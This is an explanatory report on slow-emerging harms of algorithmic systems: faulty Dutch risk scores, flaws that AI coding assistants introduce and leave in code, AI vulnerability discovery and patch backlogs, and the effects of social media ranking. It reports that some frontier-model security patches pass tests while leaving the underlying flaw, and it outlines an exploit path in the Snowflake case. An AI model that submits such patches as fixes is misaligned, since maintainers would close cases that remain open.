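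The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. A third error classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners, which cancelled out the swap for that group. All three errors dated from 2018, so the software had never applied the formulas correctly. In a simulation, the risk category for general reoffending was too low in about 14 per cent of cases and too high in 7 per cent. The simulation covered every possible combination of answers, so the shares among real defendants may be different.

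A programmer with the published paper could have found the wrong weight on the first day, without waiting for data. The possible discrimination is harder to assess. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling, but the services decided that it did not discriminate and took no steps to measure whether it did. They had already neutralised the input for migration background by giving everyone the same value. Income and a neighbourhood score could still act as proxies for it, and their effect remains unknown.

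The inspectorate told the services about its first findings in July 2025, and they paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), written answers to parliament, state secretary Van Bruggen said that an earlier pause would have been irresponsible because staff first needed new working arrangements. At the usual rate, staff would have used the score about 25,000 more times in those seven months, though the services had begun work on correcting the software.

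### Calls for a halt in 2026

In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called for a halt to data-driven profiling in the enforcement of fraud and criminal law until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The government had set up this advisory body partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal. The commission pointed out that citizens often do not know that an agency is profiling them or which criteria it uses.

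The commission's final report repeated the advice and named DUO as an example (Cursor, *State Commission*). In June Amnesty International went further and demanded a legal ban on risk profiling by public bodies (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). In March the justice minister, Van Weel, had told parliament that he saw no need for measures beyond the EU's AI Act (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026).

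Those answers concerned the Crime Anticipation System, which the police had already abandoned. The system divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated the chance of particular crimes in each square from recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby. The police used it from October 2015 and began phasing it out on 1 December 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. The public learned of this only in February 2026, when the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly dropped the system.

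Van Weel said that the system no longer met current standards and that repairing it was not worth the effort. It was also unclear how much it had helped the police. Amnesty International had warned that it could reinforce existing prejudice. Van Weel replied that the police had received no indications of actual discrimination and that the system rated places, not people. He conceded that it might have led to heavier policing of some neighbourhoods. When its use ended after ten years, there was still no public answer to whether the system was biased.

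### Would people choose more fairly?

Agencies often defend risk scores by arguing that staff would be no fairer without them. The probation services adopted OxRec partly to counter their employees' unconscious bias, and told them in an internal podcast that their judgement without it was no better than tossing a coin. In a Dutch trial, the formula was better than a coin toss, but not by much. It scored 0.68 at telling reoffenders from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trial tested the formula as published, whereas staff were using the faulty software.

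Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024) reports that the education ministry admitted DUO's home visits fell disproportionately on students whose surnames did not sound Dutch. The score did not use surnames. The pattern might have arisen because such students more often lived near their parents, or the names may have influenced DUO's staff, who could see them and made the final selection. Comparing students with the same score would help separate the two explanations.

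*Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports another case, which came to light in October 2026. The fraud unit of the Dutch benefits agency UWV had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily than others. The agency's board had had an internal analysis of this since December, which suggests that unequal treatment by staff can also go unacknowledged for months.

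Human decisions are harder to audit than risk scores. The inspectorate could rerun OxRec with and without its errors, but Van Bruggen told parliament that nobody could establish whether those errors had changed the probation officers' advice, because the officers' reasoning could not be reconstructed. However, a score applies the same mistake to everyone it assesses. Prejudiced officials at DUO would have affected only the files they handled, while one badly chosen rule affected students throughout the country for more than a decade.

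An agency that believes its score is fairer than its staff can test this by selecting some files by score, some by staff judgment and the rest at random, then having investigators check them all without knowing how each was chosen. The random files would show how common fraud is in each group, which the other files cannot. Amsterdam compared a welfare model with its caseworkers in a pilot before deciding whether to adopt it. DUO and the tax authority could have done the same in their first year.

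## Flaws in AI-written code

Withdrawing a coding assistant does not fix flaws in released programs that it helped to write, because those programs run without it. Someone has to find and correct the flaws in each program, and then every user has to install the corrected version. A risk score, by contrast, stops affecting new people once its operator switches it off.

In public projects, 22.7 per cent of the problems that AI assistants had introduced were still in the code when researchers checked. Most of these problems were minor, and attackers use only a small share of known flaws. AI tools have also become very good at finding flaws, including some that went unnoticed for decades, but they find them faster than people can fix them.

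### From commit to patch

Suppose that in January 2025 a coding assistant adds a customer search to an open-source booking library, a package of code that anyone can use in their own software. The code puts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a command instead of a name can read every customer's record. The search works, and a programmer approves the change, called a commit.

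The library's maintainers release the new version in March, and a chain of dental clinics builds it into its appointment site. In September a developer at another company uses a coding agent to build a similar search. The agent finds the library among the company's files and copies the pattern. In March 2026 a researcher discovers the original flaw, and within a week the maintainers publish a warning and a corrected version. An attacker reads the warning in June, notices that the clinics still run the old version and downloads their patient records. The clinics update in July. The other company never hears about the problem, because the warning names only the library.

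In this example, the flaw was latent for fifteen months after release, and the harm began only after someone had found it. A published fix protects those who install it, but attackers can also use it to locate the flaw. If the developer had withdrawn the assistant in February 2025, a month after the commit, the later events would have been the same.

Nobody seems to have publicly documented an AI-written flaw through all of these steps, but real cases cover some of them. In a Microsoft data tool, GitHub's assistant Copilot wrote a database query much like the one in the example, and it stayed in the code for several weeks before a maintainer removed it. Corrections can also fail to reach users who install every update. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi discusses his search for security fixes that developers had made in a project's main code but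 left out of a released version.

### Flaws as templates for new code

There is experimental evidence that coding agents copy security flaws from existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents identical tasks in two versions of a project that differed only in how secure the similar existing code was. Across 20 such pairs from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure.

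The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where agents built new web applications in a folder that already held others. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower than in an empty folder. The C and C++ tasks all came from places where a dangerous memory error was already known, so the larger effect in those tasks probably overstates the effect on ordinary work.

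When asked to review their insecure code, the agents identified the flaw they had copied in 69.9 per cent of cases. When asked to explain how they had written the code, they said in 76.5 per cent of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. Instructions to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it, so a separate review after the code is written might work better than a warning beforehand.

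In the stock model, a flaw like this is a harm that multiplies as it is copied, at a rate that depends on all the agents and programmers who later work near it. Copying nearby code can also be useful. Agents wrote more secure applications alongside secure ones than in an empty folder, so correcting a flaw also gives them a good example to copy.

### How many problems stay in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what happens to AI-written code after it is added to a project. It covers 302,600 commits from 6,299 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each commit was explicitly marked as written or co-written by one of five AI assistants. The researchers ran static analysis, which searches code for known bad patterns without running it, on the files just before and after each commit. They attributed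 a problem to the commit if it appeared only afterwards, on a line that the commit had changed.

They found 484,366 problems, which came from only 9 per cent of the commits. Of the problems, 89.3 per cent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6.0 per cent were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7 per cent were security issues. Many of the security issues are risky coding practices that an attacker could exploit only if someone later changed the surrounding code.

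Liu and colleagues then looked for each problem in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 105,364 were still there.

| Age of the problem | Tracked | Still present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

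The share of problems left hardly differs between the groups, which suggests that developers remove most problems within weeks and leave the rest alone. If they removed problems at a steady rate, the oldest group would have by far the smallest share left. The groups come from different months and projects, though, so the table doesn't track any one set of problems over time.

The number of problems remaining in the code is growing mainly because assistants are introducing them faster. Assistants introduced more than twice as many in the most recent three months as in the three months before, and almost half of the problems still present are less than three months old. Some have lasted much longer. In December 2024 the coding agent Devin wrote a web request with no time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever if the other server does not answer. The request was still in the project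 when the study ended.

The 22.7 per cent figure is weak evidence about dangerous flaws. Liu and colleagues report it for all types of problem together, and security issues are such a small part of the total that nearly all or nearly none of them could have survived. The measurement is also noisy. When two of the researchers checked 99 problems by hand, about one in seven was a false alarm. A problem also counted as resolved if someone had deleted or rewritten the whole file, even if nobody had noticed the problem.

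AI assistants also repair code. Their commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. That ratio is a concern for a project that accepts many such commits. However, both AI assistants and human programmers have more chances to add a flaw than to fix one when they mostly write new features.

Liu and colleagues decided against a human baseline because programmers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a group of supposedly human commits would contain AI-written code. Their results show that problems in AI-written code accumulate, but not whether human programmers would have left fewer. Most AI changes may also make no difference to security. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined changes proposed by AI agents that nobody had commented on and found that 98.5 per cent of them left the number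 of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged.

### Whether AI-written code lasts longer

Other researchers have compared AI-written with human-written code by measuring how long each line lasts before someone changes or deletes it, but their results conflict. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether the method of measurement could explain the disagreement. They took 854,139 lines that humans and AI agents had added to 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen.

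Code from agents that work under a programmer's supervision, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. The choice of method changed the size of that difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works with less supervision, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three did, about as many as when they randomly shuffled the labels showing who had written the code.

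Lines are a misleading unit because one decision can affect thousands of them. If a developer deletes a file of 5,000 lines, a simple count records 5,000 separate changes. In an earlier analysis of the same data, the team found that developers had changed 30 per cent of human-written lines. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the team included code generated by tools or copied from other projects. The share for AI-written lines stayed at about 23 per cent.

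Even a perfect measurement of how long lines of code survive would not show how long flaws last. A line may survive because it is good or because nobody has looked at it. In the booking library, a programmer could rename a variable in the search function, which would count as changing the line but leave the flaw in place. Many flaws are missing lines, such as a check nobody wrote, and a missing line has no lifetime to measure.

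Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Xia and Miller, who found that developers replaced AI-written and human-written code at similar rates but changed the AI-written code more often to correct defects. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they identified them. Simple keyword rules identified corrections poorly, while language models agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

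### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

The most serious flaws usually get a CVE number, which identifies them in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. SSLab, a research group at Georgia Tech, traces such flaws back to AI tools. By 24 March 2026, its *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 of them and rated 43 high or critical.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes how the group traces vulnerabilities back from their fixes. Software finds the commit that fixed a vulnerability, identifies the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines, and checks that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author label. A language model then judges whether the earlier commit caused the flaw.

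This method misses many cases. It works only if the fix is public, which was true for only 24 per cent of the 46,831 security notices, and if the programmer left the AI tool's signature in place. Hanqing Zhao, a member of the group, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose developers seem to have relied heavily on AI to write it. It has more than 300 security notices, but the group could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the number detected. This is a guess based on projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

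*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined two methods to find 850,157 commits by the assistant Claude Code. Searching for the tool's own account, the method most earlier studies had relied on, found only 3.3 per cent of them. The Georgia Tech group checks several kinds of AI signature, so it should miss far fewer. But some assistants leave almost no trace in commits for any method to find.

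A signature can also point to the wrong author. In June 2026, a commit to a public project of the data company Snowflake let anyone who filed a report with a specially written title run commands on the machine that processed the project's updates. Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira*, blamed Copilot, which the commit named as co-author. According to ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, GitHub attributed the flaw to human error. Some of the 78 cases may involve similar mistakes, but probably far fewer than the number of cases the method misses.

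Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases for seven months of 2025 and 56 for the first three months of 2026. Programmers were using AI tools much more by then, so the rise doesn't show that the tools had become more error-prone. The most recent figures are also incomplete, as they are in the incident databases.

### Old flaws that AI has found

AI tools have recently shown how long flaws can stay hidden in human-written code. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe telling the model to look for a vulnerability in a program and then leaving it to work alone. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check.

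The oldest reported flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A computer that receives data over the internet tells the sender which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could crash the machine remotely by sending an implausible starting number that made a calculation overflow. The search that found this flaw and several dozen others took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

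The video software FFmpeg had a flaw in how it numbers the sections of each frame when decoding a video. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no section", so a frame with enough sections would contain a real one with that number. Programmers made this mistake in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it. Human reviewers and automated tests then missed it for sixteen years.

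These examples don't show how long flaws last on average. Carlini and colleagues say that many of their findings were ten or twenty years old, but they picked out the most striking ones, and flaws that programmers caught within a week were no longer there to find. AI-written code is too new for anyone to know whether its flaws can last as long. They will probably be found sooner, because models can now search new code as soon as it is written. In October 2026, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reported another search, which covered 25 projects.

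### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding a flaw sooner can shorten the detection lag, but someone still has to write the patch and users have to install it. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, developers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had found.

A growing backlog of known flaws can still be an improvement, as a hypothetical project with 500 hidden flaws shows. If people find five a month and fix them at once, clearing them all takes 100 months. If an AI tool finds 50 a month but the maintainers can fix only 20, the tool finds every flaw in ten months, with 300 still waiting for a fix. The maintainers need another 15 months to fix those, so they finish in 25 months instead of 100.

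This result depends on the favourable assumptions that attackers don't find the same flaws first and that the project stops acquiring new ones. The first is less likely to hold when attackers have similar tools. As for the second, if coding assistants add 20 flaws a month, the maintainers will never catch up.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026, after people had sent him large numbers of AI reports describing invented ones. The reports have since become much better, but his work has not decreased. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report takes hours or days, and longer if it is a good one, whereas fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Checking reports before they reach maintainers would help. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports.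 They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Large organisations, which must install the fixes, face the same problem. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. Hurried patches may also be breaking systems, although it is unclear how much they contributed to the outages at several large organisations that November.

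Published vulnerabilities have increased more than discoveries have. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the increase in published vulnerabilities partly to AI and partly to organisations that have begun assigning identification numbers to many more flaws, including a backlog of older, previously unnumbered ones.

AI could in principle write the patches too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The patches rarely removed every way of exploiting the flaw while preserving the program's behavior. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, which is worse than an obvious failure because the maintainers may close the case. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but a project that accepts such patches unchecked could mark vulnerabilities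 as fixed when they are still in its code.

### How many known flaws attackers use

Most published vulnerabilities never seem to hurt anyone. The security company VulnCheck records which ones attackers have used. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 whose first evidence of an attack came in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4 per cent of the number published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. The percentage fell because more vulnerabilities were published. The number newly exploited rose by 10 per cent from the previous six months.

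Many of the 495 flaws were old, so the 1.4 per cent is not the chance that attackers will eventually use a given flaw. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that about 30 per cent had been public for more than a year when the first evidence of an attack appeared, and 55 for more than four years. Attackers had used 23 per cent on or before the day of publication. The median time from publication to evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. In the invented project, a flaw found in the tenth month could wait fifteen months for a patch, so maintainers should deal first with the flaws that attackers are most likely to use.

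So far, flaws discovered with the help of AI look no more dangerous than others. Garrity found evidence that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent. This is reassuring but early evidence, since the most capable bug-hunting models had been available for at most three months when the study period ended. In October, *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reported that attackers were using another AI-discovered flaw, which let them take over file servers.

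Nobody has published a comparable figure for flaws that AI wrote. Zhao says that the vulnerabilities his group found lead to breaches, but if the general ratio applied to them, attackers would have used about one of the 78. OpenClaw may be the closest thing to a real example, since VulnCheck lists it among the AI products whose flaws attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, and AI tools probably wrote much of its code. It may be impossible to establish whether those tools wrote the lines that the attackers used, because most of the signatures are gone.

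## Effects of recommender systems found by later research

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, and in what order. Social media companies have ranked their feeds this way for years, but outside researchers have rarely been able to measure the effects, and then only years later. They have good evidence that ranking changes what people see. Whether it changes people's political opinions is less certain, and researchers still dispute whether social media makes teenagers depressed. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that switching off a feed's algorithm may not undo its effects.

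### Why the effects are hard to see

A single post rarely does anyone measurable harm. Suppose a feed makes its users more depressed by an average of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ). If 10 per cent of them would have needed treatment without the feed, about 10.9 per cent need it with the feed. Among 10 million users, that is roughly 90,000 more people needing treatment, none of whom could tell that the feed was responsible.

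For a difference of d standard deviations, the rule of thumb for sample sizes in audits becomes n ≈ 16/d², so detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,400 people in each group. Any large platform has that many users, but the comparison also needs a group that the feed has not affected. In late 2020, 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). People who did not use it probably differed from users in other ways, and they still lived among users.

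Users also shape their own feeds. Someone who is already angry may follow angry accounts, so finding that angry people have angry feeds doesn't show which came first. An experiment can separate the two, but the company controls the feed and holds the data. The political scientist Andrew Guess describes the relevant data as "locked up inside the platforms themselves" in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Outsiders may not even know which algorithm was running, because platforms keep no public register of significant changes, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

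### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this would be better for users' well-being. The company was also worried that people were commenting and sharing less. Staff had written the first version of the formula behind the change in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 reported by CNN. A spokeswoman replied that the company had researched the change extensively and tested several versions before the launch.

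*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how Facebook scored interactions with posts. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how the people involved were connected. Before those adjustments, a post with 600 likes and no comments would score 600, while a post that started an argument with 30 significant comments would score at least 900.

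The first signs of trouble came within months. In May 2018 a Facebook employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" in a presentation, according to Gizmodo. That summer, many users told the company's researchers that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading furthest. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from about half to 80 per cent, and that the team attributed this to the new algorithm.

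Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes, including an end to favouring posts that were predicted to attract comments and shares as they passed from user to user. In early tests on health and civic posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other topics if that meant a material loss of engagement. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

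CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) recounts how the public learned of the internal research in September 2021. That was 44 months after Facebook announced the change. The company's own researchers had linked the change to more negative politics by April 2019 at the latest, so Facebook had this evidence at least 29 months before the public did. As with the harms missing from company filings, nothing had forced Facebook to disclose it.

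The leaked documents are good evidence that the formula rewarded hostile posts, since company researchers had no obvious reason to invent a problem with their employer's product. They do not show that users became angrier or more polarised. The parties and BuzzFeed may have been glad to blame an algorithm, the parties for their own conduct and BuzzFeed for its falling traffic. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the period began before the new formula, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain much of the rise.

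### Twitter's holdout group

A company can measure a new feature's effects by withholding it from a random group of users, called a holdout group. When Twitter began using machine learning to rank its main feed in 2016, it kept 1 per cent of its users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first.

Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They calculated how much further a set of posts travelled with ranking:

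amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached / share of holdout users reached) − 1.

If a party's posts reach 10 per cent of the holdout group and 25 per cent of the others, the amplification is 150 per cent.

Researchers studied posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party on the right more than the largest on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 per cent and the Liberals by 43 per cent. In the seventh country, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief.

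The true effects were probably larger, because the holdout users also saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. But the study measured only what people saw. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) comes a little closer to measuring opinions. It reports that Twitter's ranking selected posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than a chronological feed did, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The selected posts also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. These were reactions to particular posts and may not have lasted.

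### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, academics ran a series of experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for about three months.

| Change | Users studied | Result on Facebook | Significant effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | Content from untrustworthy sources up by more than two thirds, uncivil content down by almost half | None |
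| No reshared posts | 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | None |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Share of such posts at 36% instead of 54% | None |

In the third experiment, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of eight political attitudes. One possible reason any effects were small is that politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook. Civic content accounted for about 7 per cent of the median user's views.

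The first experiment drew the most criticism. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment to limit false claims about the election. In their data, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent around that time. The original study found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the gap under Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have been about 22 per cent (1 − 0.59/0.76). By this rough estimate, the ordinary algorithm still filtered out some untrustworthy content, but much less than the study implied.

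The criticism also weakens the result on attitudes, because if the algorithmic feed was calmer than usual, the experiment cannot rule out that the usual feed polarises people. The experiment would be hard to repeat. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the project depended on a degree of cooperation from Meta that is unlikely to recur. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the project's independent observer considered the studies rigorous, but thought Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

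The participants had also been using algorithmic feeds before the study, so removing the algorithm for three months measured only the effects that could be reversed in that time. These may be smaller than the algorithm's original effects.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 users of X could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

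Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). It did not measurably change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed, switching it off moved the index only 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04, small enough to rule out a full reversal of 0.12 in this group.

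| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

After seven weeks, people who had been given the algorithm answered much like those who had already been using it. People who had it taken away also still answered that way.

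Gauthier and colleagues think this is largely because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these users would still see the activists' posts after switching back. In a small subsample, the researchers examined people's chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The feeds of users who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had stayed on the chronological setting.

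However, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. It was switched on for some users and off for others, and those who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand were older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who reject the default setting may also differ in personality. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said they had not expected such a one-sided result. The explanation may therefore have come after the finding, and it needs a separate test. Researchers could switch the algorithm on for a random half of chronological users, switch it off after seven weeks and survey everyone again some months later.

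Until then, a lasting effect seems the most likely explanation but is unproven. If it is correct, X would have to do more than switch off the algorithm to undo the effect. For example, it could show users which accounts they followed because of its recommendations and ask whether they want to keep following them.

Other interventions may achieve more than turning off the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that kept the algorithm but changed how prominently it displayed hostile political posts to 1,256 users of X. In ten days, this changed users' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Improving the algorithm might therefore undo more of the harm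 than removing it.

### Teenagers and depression

Courts have begun to hear claims that social media harms its users, but the evidence still has many gaps, as Bernard (2026) notes in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*. Most studies also measure social media use as a whole, so they cannot show how much of any harm comes from how recommender systems rank content.

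The best evidence of harm comes from randomised trials. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials with 1,491 participants and found that cutting down on social media reduced symptoms of depression by 0.25 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who cut down would have fewer symptoms than about 60 per cent of those who did not. The trials averaged about 150 participants, too few for most of them to detect such an effect reliably on their own. Participants also knew whether they had cut down, which could have influenced how they said they felt.

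Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Compulsive social media use and depression seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but the study found no similar cycle for anxiety. Because the study didn't randomly assign participants, something else, such as trouble at home, could have caused both the compulsive use and the depression.

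*Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) finds only a weak link between time spent on social media and anxiety or depression. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combined its own French experiment with earlier ones and estimated that deactivating Facebook improved well-being by just 0.05 standard deviations. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which telling people to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. Most of them exceeded the limit, though, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of giving people limits than about the effect of using social media less.

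Recent studies have not settled the matter. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) found that symptoms of depression fell by 24.8 per cent among young adults who took a week's break from social media. But the study did not assign the break at random, and several psychologists quoted in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) thought this left room for bias. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports possible benefits for heavy users who already had symptoms of depression or anxiety. If the harm is concentrated in such people, it could be serious for them even when the average effect is small.

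Two planned trials may be more informative because they involve teenagers. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026) describes a British trial that will assign whole schools to reduce social media use or not. It had not begun recruiting when it was registered in July 2026. A pupil who quits social media alone may lose touch with friends, which could cancel out any benefit, but pupils at the schools assigned to cut down would do so together. Veeva's *Does Social Media Impact Adolescent Mental Health?* lists a trial of 500 adolescents whose parents are about to buy them their first smartphone. This trial could directly measure the harm of starting to use social media. Most other trials measure what happens when people stop, so they will underestimate that harm if the effects last, as those of X's algorithm may.

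### How much sooner a holdout group could have found these effects

The effects of ranking on what people see are well established, and a holdout group could have revealed them years earlier. Twitter had such a group from 2016, but the results on political content appeared only in October 2021. The group was so large that the company could probably have produced similar figures within weeks of the launch. It had been comparing the group with other users, but to improve its ranking. A permanent holdout group does little to inform the public sooner unless outsiders can use the data or the company has to publish the results.

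If Facebook had kept 1 per cent of its American users on the old formula in 2018, it would have had a comparison group of roughly two million people. By that spring it could have measured whether the new formula was showing people more hostile posts, more than three years before the public found out. But the comparison would have missed the Polish party's shift to more negative posts, because users on the old formula would have seen those posts too. To detect that shift, Facebook would have needed to launch the formula later in some countries than in others, and with only a few dozen countries to compare, the answer would have been less certain.

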